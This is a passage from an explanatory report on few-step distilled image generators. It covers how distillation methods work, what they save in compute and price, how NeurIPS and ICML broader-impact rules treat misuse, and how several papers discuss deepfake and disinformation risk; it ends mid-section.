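# Few-step image generators and misuse: whether cheaper images mean more fake content, and what a broader-impacts statement can honestly claim

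## What is a few-step image generator, and how much cheaper does it make an image?

A few-step image generator is an AI model that turns a text prompt into a picture in about one to four passes through a neural network, while most image models need dozens. Researchers usually build one by distillation, which means training a fast model, the student, to reproduce the results of a slow model, the teacher, in fewer passes. The earliest such students date from 2021. By late 2026, people could download few-step models for free or rent them for a fraction of a cent per picture.

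Faster image generation is useful for things such as design tools that redraw a picture while the user is still typing. It also makes fake photographs quicker to produce, and the researchers who build these models disagree about how much that matters. Many of their papers include a broader-impacts statement, a passage on the good and bad effects the work may have on society. In these statements, some researchers warn that speed lowers the barrier to misuse, some attribute the risk to the teacher model, and some see no impact to discuss. They disagree about marginal risk, the risk that a new method adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Where anyone can already download the teacher, a student that produces much the same pictures adds risk mainly by saving time and money, unless distillation also weakens the safeguards. How much it saves depends on how the models work.

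### From noise to picture

Most openly available image generators are diffusion models or flow models, and both learn from pictures that someone has deliberately spoiled. To train a diffusion model, a program takes a real picture and mixes in random noise:

noisy picture = α × picture + σ × noise

As the noise level rises, the weight α shrinks and σ grows until only noise remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and learns to estimate the clean picture. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise, gets the network's estimate of the clean picture, removes part of the noise to move toward that estimate, and feeds the result back into the network. Each round is called a sampling step.

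Flow matching is a newer method that replaces the noise schedule with a straight line from noise to picture. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, credits it with stable training and fewer steps. At a time t between 0 and 1, the training example is (1 − t) × noise + t × picture. The network learns to predict the example's velocity along the line, which is picture − noise. To generate an image, the software starts at the noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps, numerically solving a differential equation.

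Generating an image in a single step does not work with either kind of model. Near the start, the input is almost pure noise, and a vast number of pictures could have produced it. The best single prediction is an average of them all, which is blurry. As noise is removed, fewer pictures remain possible and the prediction moves toward one of them. The sampler's path therefore bends, even though each training line was straight. According to *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the error of one straight step grows with the square of its length multiplied by how fast the velocity is changing. Halving the number of steps makes the error in each about four times as large, so the total error roughly doubles. By the same rule, cutting 50 steps to 4 without retraining the model multiplies the total error by about twelve.

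*Flash Diffusion* (Chadebec, Tasar and colleagues, 2025) gives 50 steps as typical for a high-quality image and says that better numerical solvers, which need no new training, reduce this to about 10. Commercial defaults vary. Cloudflare's (2025) example request for FLUX.2 dev, a large open model, sets 25 steps.

Guidance can double the work. To make a picture follow its prompt more closely, the software runs the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

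guided velocity = v(no prompt) + ω × (v(prompt) − v(no prompt))

The guidance scale ω is greater than 1. At ω = 5, the sampler moves five times as far in the direction that the prompt adds. *IB-Flow* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual total for large flow models at 40 to 100 network passes per image. Fifty guided steps take 100 passes, two per step. Some models have guidance built into their weights and need only one pass per step, so readers can't tell from the step count alone how much computing an image took.

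### What the student learns

The simplest form of distillation, which Eric and Troy Luhman tried in 2021, stores many pairs of starting noise and finished image from the teacher, then trains a student to turn one into the other in a single step. The student's images are worse than the teacher's, which Chadebec and colleagues attribute to pure noise holding no useful information for the student. In progressive distillation, from 2022, the student learns to do in one step what the teacher does in two, then becomes the teacher for the next round. Four rounds reduce 64 steps to 4.

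Consistency training trains a student network to map any point on a path from noise to picture straight to the picture at the end. Every point on one path leads to the same picture, so the student should give the same output at all of them. The training program picks neighboring points on a path, applies the student to both and penalizes any difference between the outputs. At the clean end of the path, the output must be the picture itself, which prevents the student from avoiding the penalty by producing the same output for every input. In theory this permits one-step generation, but Chadebec and colleagues found that such models still did not work well with a single step.

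Adversarial distillation trains the student against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the student's pictures from real ones, instead of requiring the student to follow the teacher's paths. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer separate the two well. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes two common versions. Adversarial Diffusion Distillation (ADD) combines the discriminator with a loss term that keeps the student close to its teacher. The "latent" version, LADD, applies the discriminator to the compressed representation in which most large models denoise, and uses pictures made by the teacher as training data. As a result, it needs less compute at high resolution.

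Distribution matching distillation (DMD), which researchers at MIT and Adobe presented in 2024, compares whole populations of pictures. One training round runs as follows:

1. The student makes a picture from random noise in a single pass.
2. The program adds some noise to that picture.
3. Two diffusion models estimate the clean version. One is the frozen teacher. The other, the "fake" critic, trains continuously on the student's own output.
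4. The gap between the two estimates points away from what is typical of the student and toward what is typical of the teacher. The program adjusts the student in that direction.

Each estimate gives a score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and the student's update is proportional to the difference between the two scores. This update lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When the two populations match, the difference between the scores is zero. The student does not have to produce the same image as the teacher from the same noise.

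The original DMD was unstable without stored noise–picture pairs, which take a long time to generate. In *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024) estimated that each pair takes about 5 seconds for SDXL, an open model that makes megapixel images. Pairs for 12 million prompts would therefore take about 700 days on one A100 data-center chip. Their improved method, DMD2, does not need the pairs. They measured the effect of each change with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features an image-recognition network extracts from a set of generated images and a set of real ones. A lower FID is better, though a good score does not guarantee that people will like the pictures.

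On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, here shrunk to 64×64 pixels, the original DMD scored 2.62. Removing the pairs worsened the score to 3.48. Updating the critic five times for every student update brought it back to 2.61, adding a discriminator with real photographs cut it to 1.51, and longer training cut it to 1.28. The teacher needed 511 passes to score between 1.36 and 2.32, depending on the sampler. The discriminator lets a student outperform its teacher because real photographs can correct mistakes that the teacher would otherwise pass on. A DMD2 student is therefore not purely a copy of its teacher. For SDXL and its predecessor, training included 500,000 real images for the discriminator.

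Matching SDXL's full quality in one step proved too hard, so Yin and colleagues gave the student four steps. At each step, the student predicts a clean picture, and the software adds back a smaller amount of noise before the next prediction. They trained the student on its own half-finished pictures because those are its inputs when it generates an image. On a set of 10,000 captions, the four-step student scored an FID of 19.32, against 19.36 for the teacher with 100 passes. But human judges thought the student's image looked better than the teacher's in only 24% of comparisons. The student's pictures were also slightly less varied.

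Later work separates what such a student learns into two parts. Liu and colleagues trained students with the distribution-matching part alone and got images that closely resembled the teacher's unguided output. The other part builds the teacher's guidance into the student's weights, which gives the student much of its ability to follow the prompt. The student then needs one pass per step, but users lose some control. Yin and colleagues fixed the guidance scale during training, so users cannot change it afterward.

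MeanFlow, a method from 2025, can reach one step without any teacher. An ordinary flow model learns the velocity at one instant. A MeanFlow network learns the average velocity u between a starting time s and an end time e, and adding (e − s) × u to the starting point covers the whole distance at once. Nobody can measure that average directly without tracing the path, but calculus links it to the instantaneous velocity v:

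u = v + (e − s) × du/ds

The right-hand side contains only the known training velocity, picture − noise, and the rate at which the network's output changes, so the model can be trained on real pictures alone. Consistency models can also be trained this way, by adding the same noise to a real picture at two strengths instead of using a teacher's path. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, one such model scores 3.25 on small ImageNet images, where lower is better, well ahead of the 6.20 scored by an earlier consistency model trained with a teacher. The difference matters for arguments about misuse, because a model trained without a teacher cannot inherit risk from one.

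At the scale of commercial models, however, the idea has returned as a form of distillation. *Stabilizing, Scaling & Enhancing MeanFlow for Large-scale Diffusion Distillation* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1-dev, an open model, and cuts the number of steps from 50 to 4. On a benchmark that predicts human preference, the four-step version scored higher than the 50-step original, which scored 31.26. FLUX.1 schnell, an official four-step model in the same family, scored 29.75.

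### From research to products

Few-step generation reached widely used open models in November 2023 with SDXL-Turbo, which was made with ADD. DMD and LADD followed in early 2024. In September 2025, the University of Surrey and Stability AI presented SD3.5-Flash, which takes four steps where comparable models take 30 to 50. According to Live Science's *New AI image generator runs using 10 times fewer steps*, Lenovo had licensed it by March 2026 for an AI platform that runs on the user's device. The German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 klein, a pair of four-step models, on January 15, 2026.

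Some models with "turbo" in their names need more than four steps. Z-Image-Turbo, an open model that many 2026 papers use for comparison, takes eight. So does Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in October 2026; the original takes 40, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) presents a two-step version of Z-Image-Turbo that nearly matches the eight-step one but is slightly worse at rendering text. The loss is larger when Z-Image-Turbo itself is run in two steps without retraining, which lowers its score for text inside images from 99.3 to 92.9.

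The loss of quality is usually modest by these measures. *SeFi-Image* (2026) used DMD2 to make four-step versions of a new model family and reports that the four-step version of its largest model typically scores 1 to 4 benchmark points below the full-step teacher. A buyer in late 2026 therefore loses little quality by choosing a fast model, except where a picture must contain long passages of legible text.

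Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* claims to make an image in under half a second on modern hardware. The company's speed charts come from a GB200, an expensive data-center chip, but its *FLUX.2* code page lists under a second for ordinary graphics cards. Phones take longer, but *NanoFLUX* (2026), a heavily compressed model of 2.4 billion parameters, makes an image in about 2.5 seconds on a Samsung S25 Ultra. The quickest setting of OpenAI's closed image service takes six seconds at low quality, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). People still make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, so mass use does not require sub-second generation.

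Distilling a model to use fewer steps does not change its number of parameters, so it does little to reduce the memory the model needs. Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo has 7 billion parameters, the same as the slow original. The smaller klein model fits in about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, within reach of a gaming PC, because it has only 4 billion parameters. Storing those parameters at lower precision reduces memory use by up to another 55%. When a paper or a product page says that a fast model "runs on consumer hardware", much of the reason may be its size and number format, which would have helped a slow model too.

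### What an image costs

The time for one image has a fixed part and a part that grows with the passes:

time per image = fixed overhead + passes × time per pass

The overhead covers reading the prompt, turning the compressed result into pixels and any checks on the output. None of this takes less time when the generator uses fewer steps. The following figures are illustrative, not measured, and assume 0.3 seconds of overhead, 0.05 seconds per pass and a graphics chip that rents for $2 an hour.

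| Way of generating | Passes | Time | Cost | Cost relative to 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 guided steps | 100 | 5.3 s | $0.0029 | 10.6 |
| 50 unguided steps | 50 | 2.8 s | $0.0016 | 5.6 |
| 10 guided steps, better solver | 20 | 1.3 s | $0.0007 | 2.6 |
| 4 unguided steps | 4 | 0.5 s | $0.0003 | 1 |
| 1 unguided step | 1 | 0.35 s | $0.0002 | 0.7 |

The number of passes falls 25-fold between the top row and the four-step row, but time and cost fall only 10.6-fold. Cutting to a single step saves little more, because overhead already makes up most of the total at four steps. That overhead alone takes 0.3 seconds, so no few-step method could reduce time or cost more than about 18-fold in this example. A million images would cost about $2,900 at the top row's rate and $280 at the four-step rate, a saving of about a quarter of a cent per image.

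The result depends heavily on the overhead. On the Samsung phone, *NanoFLUX* takes about 2.4 seconds for denoising and less than 0.2 for processing the prompt and decoding the picture, so cutting the number of passes would reduce the total time almost proportionally. The result depends just as much on the baseline. The four-step student reduces the computation per image by a factor of 2.6 if the user already has a good solver with 10 guided steps.

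Headline claims mix these quantities. The "500×" reduction in inference cost that Yin and colleagues announce compares 511 passes with one, on pictures 64 pixels wide. Their 25× for SDXL compares 100 passes with 4. Counted in steps, that same change is from 50 to 4, or 12.5×, which is the figure for the MeanFlow student of FLUX.1-dev. A one-step student of a 50-step teacher would be "50×" by steps, and "100×" by passes if the teacher used guidance. *AI generates high-quality images 30 times faster in a single step* (Gordon, 2024) reports a gain in speed for the first DMD, which is closer to what a user notices, though the baseline is still the slow original model. All of these numbers can be correct, but none of them measures how much less an image costs.

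Prices come closer to showing how much cheaper an image is. The table lists prices for a 1024×1024 image from the hosting companies Prodia and Cloudflare (on its *Pricing* page), from Runware's *FLUX.2 [klein] 9B* page, and from the developer Black Forest Labs' own price list, *Overview*.

| Seller | Model | Steps | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodia | FLUX.1 dev | up to 28 | $0.0200 |
| Prodia | FLUX.1 schnell | up to 4 | $0.0025 |
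| Cloudflare | FLUX.2 dev | 25 | $0.041 |
| Cloudflare | FLUX.2 klein 4B | 4 | $0.00115 |
| Runware | FLUX.2 klein 9B | 4 | $0.00078 |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 klein 9B | 4 | from $0.015 |

Prodia's pair is the fairest comparison, since the two FLUX.1 models are the same size. Using a seventh as many steps cuts the price of an image to an eighth. Cloudflare's prices differ almost 36-fold, but FLUX.2 dev has 32 billion parameters and the klein model has 4 billion. The cut from 25 steps to 4 accounts for a factor of about 6, and the remaining factor of nearly 6 reflects the smaller model and anything else that affects the price. Attributing the whole 36-fold gap to distillation would greatly overstate its effect.

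The last two rows list the same model run with four steps, but Black Forest Labs charges about 19 times as much for it as Runware does. Switching from Black Forest Labs to Runware cuts the price by a larger factor than switching from FLUX.1 dev to its four-step version at Prodia.

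## What do conferences ask authors to say about misuse?

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so conference rules affect whether a paper on a faster image generator discusses misuse. Two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), expect authors to consider how their work could harm society, and both accept a very short answer.

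### How the statement became a checklist question

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible positive and negative consequences for society. The program chairs, who oversee paper selection, wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses" as well as beneficial products. The section did not count toward the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical or general work could write that it did not apply to them. NeurIPS also set up an ethics review, in which technical reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a team of ethics experts. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) treated the requirement as a new form of governance and drew lessons from older ones, such as institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects.

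The compulsory section lasted one year. The 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, replaced it with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact, which included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative impacts. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Authors could put the discussion of negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but it had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *AI Ethics Statements* that nothing stopped authors from using the extra page for something else.

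### The rules in 2026

| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What every paper must include | A broader-impact section | A checklist answer; a section is optional | An impact statement in its own section |
| Does the discussion count toward the page limit? | No | Yes, though the checklist does not | No |
| Shortest acceptable response | "Not applicable" | "No" or "N/A" with a reason | A stock statement of two sentences |

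The NeurIPS (2026) paper template includes a checklist of 16 questions, and the conference rejects papers that omit it, without reviewing them. Question 10 is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts of "the work performed". Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify their answer in one or two sentences. "N/A" means the work has no societal impact. Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why, and neither answer is normally grounds for rejection. NeurIPS publishes the answers with every accepted paper.

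NeurIPS's pages give slightly different versions of the question. In the guidelines on its website in April 2026, the question begins with "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" and covers only negative impacts. An author who relied on the website could reasonably conclude that a technical paper need not discuss them.

Reviewers get firmer instructions. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook tells them to reward authors for being open about possible harm, and the review form has a question on whether the authors have adequately addressed their work's limitations and implications. The two highest scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review under headings that include "Deception and harassment". Ethics reviewers only advise, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

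A footnote to the review form lists a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications", meaning the harmful uses of a method that also has good ones, as an example of a clear ethics concern. A reviewer who finds such a gap should take it to the area chair, the senior researcher who handles the paper, and either request a revision or recommend rejection. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers should also disclose whether their approach could help people commit fraud, harass others or impersonate public figures. A section headed "broader impacts" is optional at NeurIPS, but leaving misuse out of a paper on an image generator altogether carries some risk.

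Question 11 covers safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, and the template lists image generators as an example. NeurIPS expects anyone who releases such a model to provide usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, but it concedes that this is difficult and asks only for a good-faith effort. For a paper on few-step generators, this question may have more practical effect than question 10, because it concerns what the authors do with the model.

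ICML (2026) requires a separate impact statement but offers a text that authors may copy word for word when the implications are already well established in the field. In it, authors state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organizers warn that if a reviewer later flags the paper, the ethics committee will see that the authors chose the stock text. ICML's *Research Ethics* policy requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, but they need not cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method.

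ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences on language research, says its checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS version. In 2025, those conferences began publishing the completed checklists with accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

### Two examples about deepfakes

Since at least 2022, NeurIPS has explained question 10 with two examples about deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings. In the 2026 template, NeurIPS calls it "legitimate" to point out that people could use better generative models to make deepfakes for disinformation, but "not needed" to mention that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could let people train deepfake models faster. A few-step method resembles the first example because it generates images, and the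 second because it speeds up an existing process.

| | Better generative model | Generic optimization algorithm | Few-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | Generators | Any neural network | Image generators |
| What it improves | Quality | Speed | Speed |
| When it helps | Whenever someone makes an image | During training | Whenever someone makes an image |

Authors who think a few-step paper should mention deepfakes can point to the word "generic". An optimization algorithm could train a tumor detector as easily as an image generator, and a person who wants deepfakes would still have to build and train a model with it. A few-step text-to-image model only makes pictures, and anyone who downloads it can type a prompt at once. Speed is also hard to separate from quality. A user limited to two passes per image gets better pictures from a good two-step student. Yin and colleagues'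 one-step student had a better FID than its teacher, which is a direct improvement in the quality of generative models.

Authors who see no need for a warning can point to the word "faster" in the NeurIPS guidelines. NeurIPS accepts that an optimization algorithm could help people who make deepfakes but doesn't require a warning, perhaps because the algorithm only saves time on something those people could already do. The same is roughly true of a distilled student model whose teacher anyone can download. Some few-step research is also quite general; the MeanFlow equation, for example, isn't specific to images. If everything that saved time needed a warning, designers of numerical solvers and graphics chips would have to give one too, and readers would soon learn to skip the warnings.

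The duty to mention misuse comes from the sentence before the examples in the template, which tells authors to point out any "direct path" to a negative application. The examples don't settle when that duty applies, because one only permits authors to raise misuse and the other only permits them to leave it out. For a text-to-image student that anyone can download, the path is about as direct as it could be. For a training equation tested on labeled thumbnails, other people would have to scale up the method and train a model before anyone could misuse it. By that standard, a paper that releases the downloadable model should mention misuse, while a paper that proposes the equation has a fair claim to the exemption. Whether speed makes misuse more common is an empirical question, and authors can mention misuse without taking a position on it.

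Changes in NeurIPS's wording have made it easier for authors to justify not discussing misuse. Its 2022 guidelines told authors to point out a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work", and warned that foundational research can have societal impacts too (NeurIPS, 2022). This made it hard to argue that the risk is inherited from the teacher model. Neither passage appears in the 2026 template. The 2022 guidelines also said that authors who identified a harm "should" discuss how to reduce it, and NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* contained the same expectation, but the 2026 template uses "could" instead.

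NeurIPS lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as a possible remedy for harms, next to restricted release and monitoring for misuse. Few-step image generation fits that wording, but efficiency does not remedy disinformation, and an author who cites it as a remedy for that misapplies the list. The item seems to have been meant for the environmental harm of training huge models, which the 2022 guidelines included and which efficiency does reduce. The template no longer lists this harm under question 10 but keeps the remedy.

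### What researchers found in the statements

Ashurst and colleagues studied the statements written under the 2020 requirement, using all 1,898 papers accepted that year. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had opted out. They found only 185 opt-outs, about 10% of all papers. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

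Most statements were short, with an average of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest was just "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. In computer vision, the area closest to image generation, statements averaged 166 words across 96 papers. Those in language papers averaged 223 words, even without the GPT-3 paper.

Ashurst and colleagues checked whether authors favored good news by counting synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a medical benefit without using any such word. Misuse seems to have come up rarely. By their count, "privacy" occurs 403 times in the whole collection and "malicious" 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements can contain "malicious", though authors may have described the same worry in other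 terms.

Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a sample of 300 statements from the same year and coded them by theme, which helps show what authors meant in a way that word counts cannot. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% of the sample discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labor. Some authors left out negative consequences, mentioned them only briefly or declared that there were none. Others discussed only the effects on their own technical field.

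Checklist answers are harder to study in bulk, because the discussion can be anywhere in the paper and the answer itself may reveal little. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) answers "Yes" to question 10 and explains that the work has negligible societal impact but its wider field has clear potential for harm. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) also answers "Yes" and states that the mostly theoretical work raises no societal or ethical concern. *Differentiable Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Predicting Cellular Responses to Gene Perturbation* (2026) answers "No" because it concentrates on improving a method. The number of "Yes" answers would therefore be a poor measure of how many authors had considered misuse.

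Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give a fuller answer in *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling*, which presents an image-generation method that matches the final FID of ordinary flow matching in fewer than 60% of the steps. They answer "Yes" and refer to an appendix that covers artistic uses, disinformation, detection and watermarking. On safeguards they answer "N/A" because they release no scraped dataset or hosted service and tested the method on standard academic benchmarks. Both answers are defensible under the template, since authors can acknowledge a risk from image generation in general while seeing none that calls for safeguards in their own release.

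Authors may now be using language models to help write some of these answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) examines whether a language model can help authors with the NeurIPS checklist. NeurIPS does not require authors to declare a model that they used only for writing or editing, so readers cannot tell whether authors thought carefully about a polished paragraph on disinformation or generated it with a single prompt.

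### Reflection or boilerplate?

The evidence that writing an impact statement makes authors think comes mainly from 2020. Three quarters of theory authors wrote something, though NeurIPS had told them they could decline. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault in which 16% of respondents had sought outside help with their statement. Some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking more than the text. The GPT-3 team included people whose main contribution was analyzing misuse, fairness and energy use. Ashurst and colleagues caution against judging the requirement by its first year, when authors had little guidance and few examples.

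The same survey supports the sceptics. The vast majority of respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Authors had little incentive to do more, because they had to submit a statement but no one set a standard for its quality. ICML's stock text reduces the effort further. Authors no longer have to invent a remote danger for a theorem, but readers can't tell whether an author considered misuse and dismissed it or never considered it.

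A larger study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), tested whether ethical objections change the research itself. It used records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which makes even rejected papers public. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of the 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 on ethical grounds. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team found later public versions of 446 of those and compared the two versions of each paper by hand.

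| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors in the last group made changes such as adding safety evaluations, removing personal identifiers or restricting access to data. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. One of the three authors they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process".

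These figures probably understate the effect of ethics review, because the study could not count projects that authors abandoned after a flag. But some of the 76 papers may have changed for unrelated reasons. The flags cover privacy, consent and fairness as well as misuse, so the 17% is not an estimate for image generators. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that adding a paragraph on harm usually leads authors to change what they build.

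Part of the problem is that reviewers see a paper only after its authors have chosen the research question, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics review before the full paper, and want authors who resubmit to disclose earlier flags in confidence. Even a quick review may come too late to affect the release of a few-step generator, since NeurIPS and ICML both let authors post a paper online before any reviewer has read it, and the model may already be public by then.

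## What have the authors of few-step papers said about misuse?

Researchers who speed up image generators differ on misuse. Some warn about speed, some attribute the risk to the teacher model, some say all fast methods share it, and some see no impact to discuss. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 show this range.

*FlashControl* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-step generator that follows a text prompt together with an outline, a body pose or a photograph with a gap to fill. IB-Flow, by Wang and colleagues, distills large models to two steps. *Beyond Trajectory Matching*, by a different team (Wang, Yun and colleagues, 2026), improves reflow, a four-step method that trains a student to move in nearly straight lines from noise to the teacher's pictures. Liu and colleagues also train four-step students. Score identity distillation (SiD), which has had a multistep version since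 2025, can train one-step and four-step students without any real pictures. *Contextual Flow Matching* (Bajpai, Verma and Hanawal, 2026) is an accelerator rather than a few-step generator. It trains no student, but makes existing models more than 2.5 times as fast by choosing the number of steps to suit each prompt.

| Team and method | Risk named | Is speed blamed? | Safeguards mentioned | Evidence on misuse |
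|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, FlashControl | Misleading pictures | Yes | Usage restrictions, provenance tools, safety filters | None |
| Wang and colleagues, IB-Flow | Deepfakes, disinformation | Yes | Watermarks, provenance records | None |
| Developers of multistep SiD | Use of models trained on uncurated or sensitive data | Yes | Guidelines and safeguards, unspecified | None |
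| Liu and colleagues, continuous-time distribution matching | Misinformation, copyright infringement | No | Content filters, watermarks, provenance records | None |
| Wang and colleagues, reflow | Disinformation, non-consensual imagery | Yes, for all fast methods | Watermarks, provenance records, detectors | None |
| Bajpai and colleagues, adaptive step counts | None | No | None | None |

These papers are examples, not a random sample, so the table can't show how common each position is. None of the six teams cites an incident, a survey or an experiment on misuse. None mentions fraud, and only the reflow team mentions non-consensual imagery. Several recommend safeguards, but mostly for other people to apply. The IB-Flow team addresses "the community", Liu and colleagues address whoever deploys their models, and the SiD developers call for continued work by researchers in general.

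### Speed lowers the barrier

Nguyen and colleagues warn, at the end of a list of limitations, that fast one-step generation "may lower the cost of creating misleading visual content". Their timings support the part about cost. On an A100 chip, their slow teacher takes 2.06 seconds to make a picture 512 pixels wide, and the student takes 0.043 seconds. One chip could therefore make about 84,000 pictures an hour instead of 1,750. At a rent of $2 an hour, the saving is about a tenth of a cent per picture. The paper does not discuss whether that saving matters to someone who wants to mislead people.

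A better argument for their warning is that speed can make fakes more convincing. The student makes 48 pictures in the time the teacher needs for one, so a user can produce 48 versions of a fake and keep the best. FlashControl also gives the user more control than a text prompt does. Its pose and gap-filling controls would help someone put a public figure in a compromising posture or replace one object in a real photograph. The advantage of speed is limited, though, because someone still has to look through the 48 pictures, and that soon takes longer than making them.

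The IB-Flow team warns that its method's speed could help with "the rapid creation of deceptive synthetic media" and that making near-photorealistic images in two steps "complicates the task of real-time detection". But a detector examines a finished picture, which carries no record of how long it took to make. Speed could still make detection harder if it led people to upload more pictures than a platform can check, or if two-step models left different traces from the ones detectors have learned to recognize. It could also matter in a live video call, where a fake that takes two seconds per frame would be obvious and one that takes a twentieth of a second might not be. The team does not say which of these it means, and it did not run a detector on its pictures.

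The SiD paper raises a different concern, that its method "may lower the barrier to deploying models trained on uncurated or sensitive data". This applies more to people who run image models, perhaps as a service for others, than to people who make a single fake. Offering a slow model to thousands of users is expensive, and distillation removes much of that expense.

Training a student is also cheap. The table lists the computing each team reports using, priced at $2 per chip-hour for every type of chip. Real prices differ, so the costs are rough.

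| Student | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiD, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 H100s, 3 to 5 hours | 24–40 | $50–80 |
| FlashControl | 8 H100s, 4 hours | 32 | $64 |
| Reflow, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 H200s, about a day | 48 | $96 |
| Continuous-time distribution matching | 16 A100s, about a day | 384 | $770 |
| IB-Flow | 32 A100s, about 1.5 days | 1,152 | $2,300 |

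The reflow figure is for improving a student that someone else had already distilled, and the FlashControl figure leaves out three hours spent training the teacher. Failed attempts would add to all of these figures. Even so, a person with a few hundred dollars and some skill could speed up an older open model. SiD needs only the slow model's weights, because it can train on the model's own output. This makes the SiD developers' warning more serious than it first appears, because someone who had trained a slow model further on private or abusive pictures could speed it up without waiting for a researcher to publish a fast version.

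### The risk comes from the teacher

Liu and colleagues name misinformation and copyright infringement as risks but describe them as "largely inherited from the underlying teacher model rather than amplified by our method". They reason that their method only distills an existing model and adds no new generative capabilities or training data.

The reason is a good one for their own students. They trained them on 200,000 text prompts and no real pictures, so all the guidance on what a picture should look like came from the teacher. They also report as a limitation that the student is unlikely to learn anything the teacher handles poorly. If the teacher cannot draw a convincing banknote, the student probably can't either. Any objection to what the student can depict also applies to the teacher, which was available first.

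Liu and colleagues claim that the risk of misuse is inherited and not amplified. The first claim is about what the pictures can show, and the second is about the number of harmful pictures people make. Their argument about capabilities supports only the first, because a method that adds no new capabilities could still change that number.

The IB-Flow team, too, lists as a limitation that its students are bounded by what the teacher can do, but it still warns about deepfakes because of the speed. The two teams therefore agree about capabilities but disagree about whether a faster way to make the same pictures is a risk in itself.

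The argument is weaker for other few-step methods whose developers added training data. The SiD developers got their best results by adding 480,000 real pictures with captions, which cut the FID of their four-step SDXL student from 21.04 to 13.25. Real pictures also improved DMD2. These improvements don't show that either student can make a new kind of harmful picture.

FlashControl's risk is less purely inherited, because Nguyen and colleagues trained the teacher themselves. They used 2 million pictures to teach it to follow outlines, poses and other controls, and then distilled it. Other tools already offered similar control, so FlashControl's marginal risk may still be small. An author who says that a risk is inherited should therefore say which model it comes from and whether other people already had that model.

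Nguyen and colleagues also mention inheritance, but of safeguards. In their NeurIPS checklist, they list "content-safety filters inherited from the underlying pretrained generators" among the measures for responsible release. A filter that runs as a separate program does not pass from teacher to student through distillation, so whoever offers the student has to install it again. A safeguard built into the teacher's weights may or may not survive distillation, and a later section covers tests of this.

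### Every fast method has the same risk

The reflow team concedes that more efficient generators "could lower the barrier to producing disinformation or non-consensual imagery". It qualifies this concern by adding that the risk is "shared by generative-model acceleration methods in general" and that existing countermeasures "remain fully applicable".

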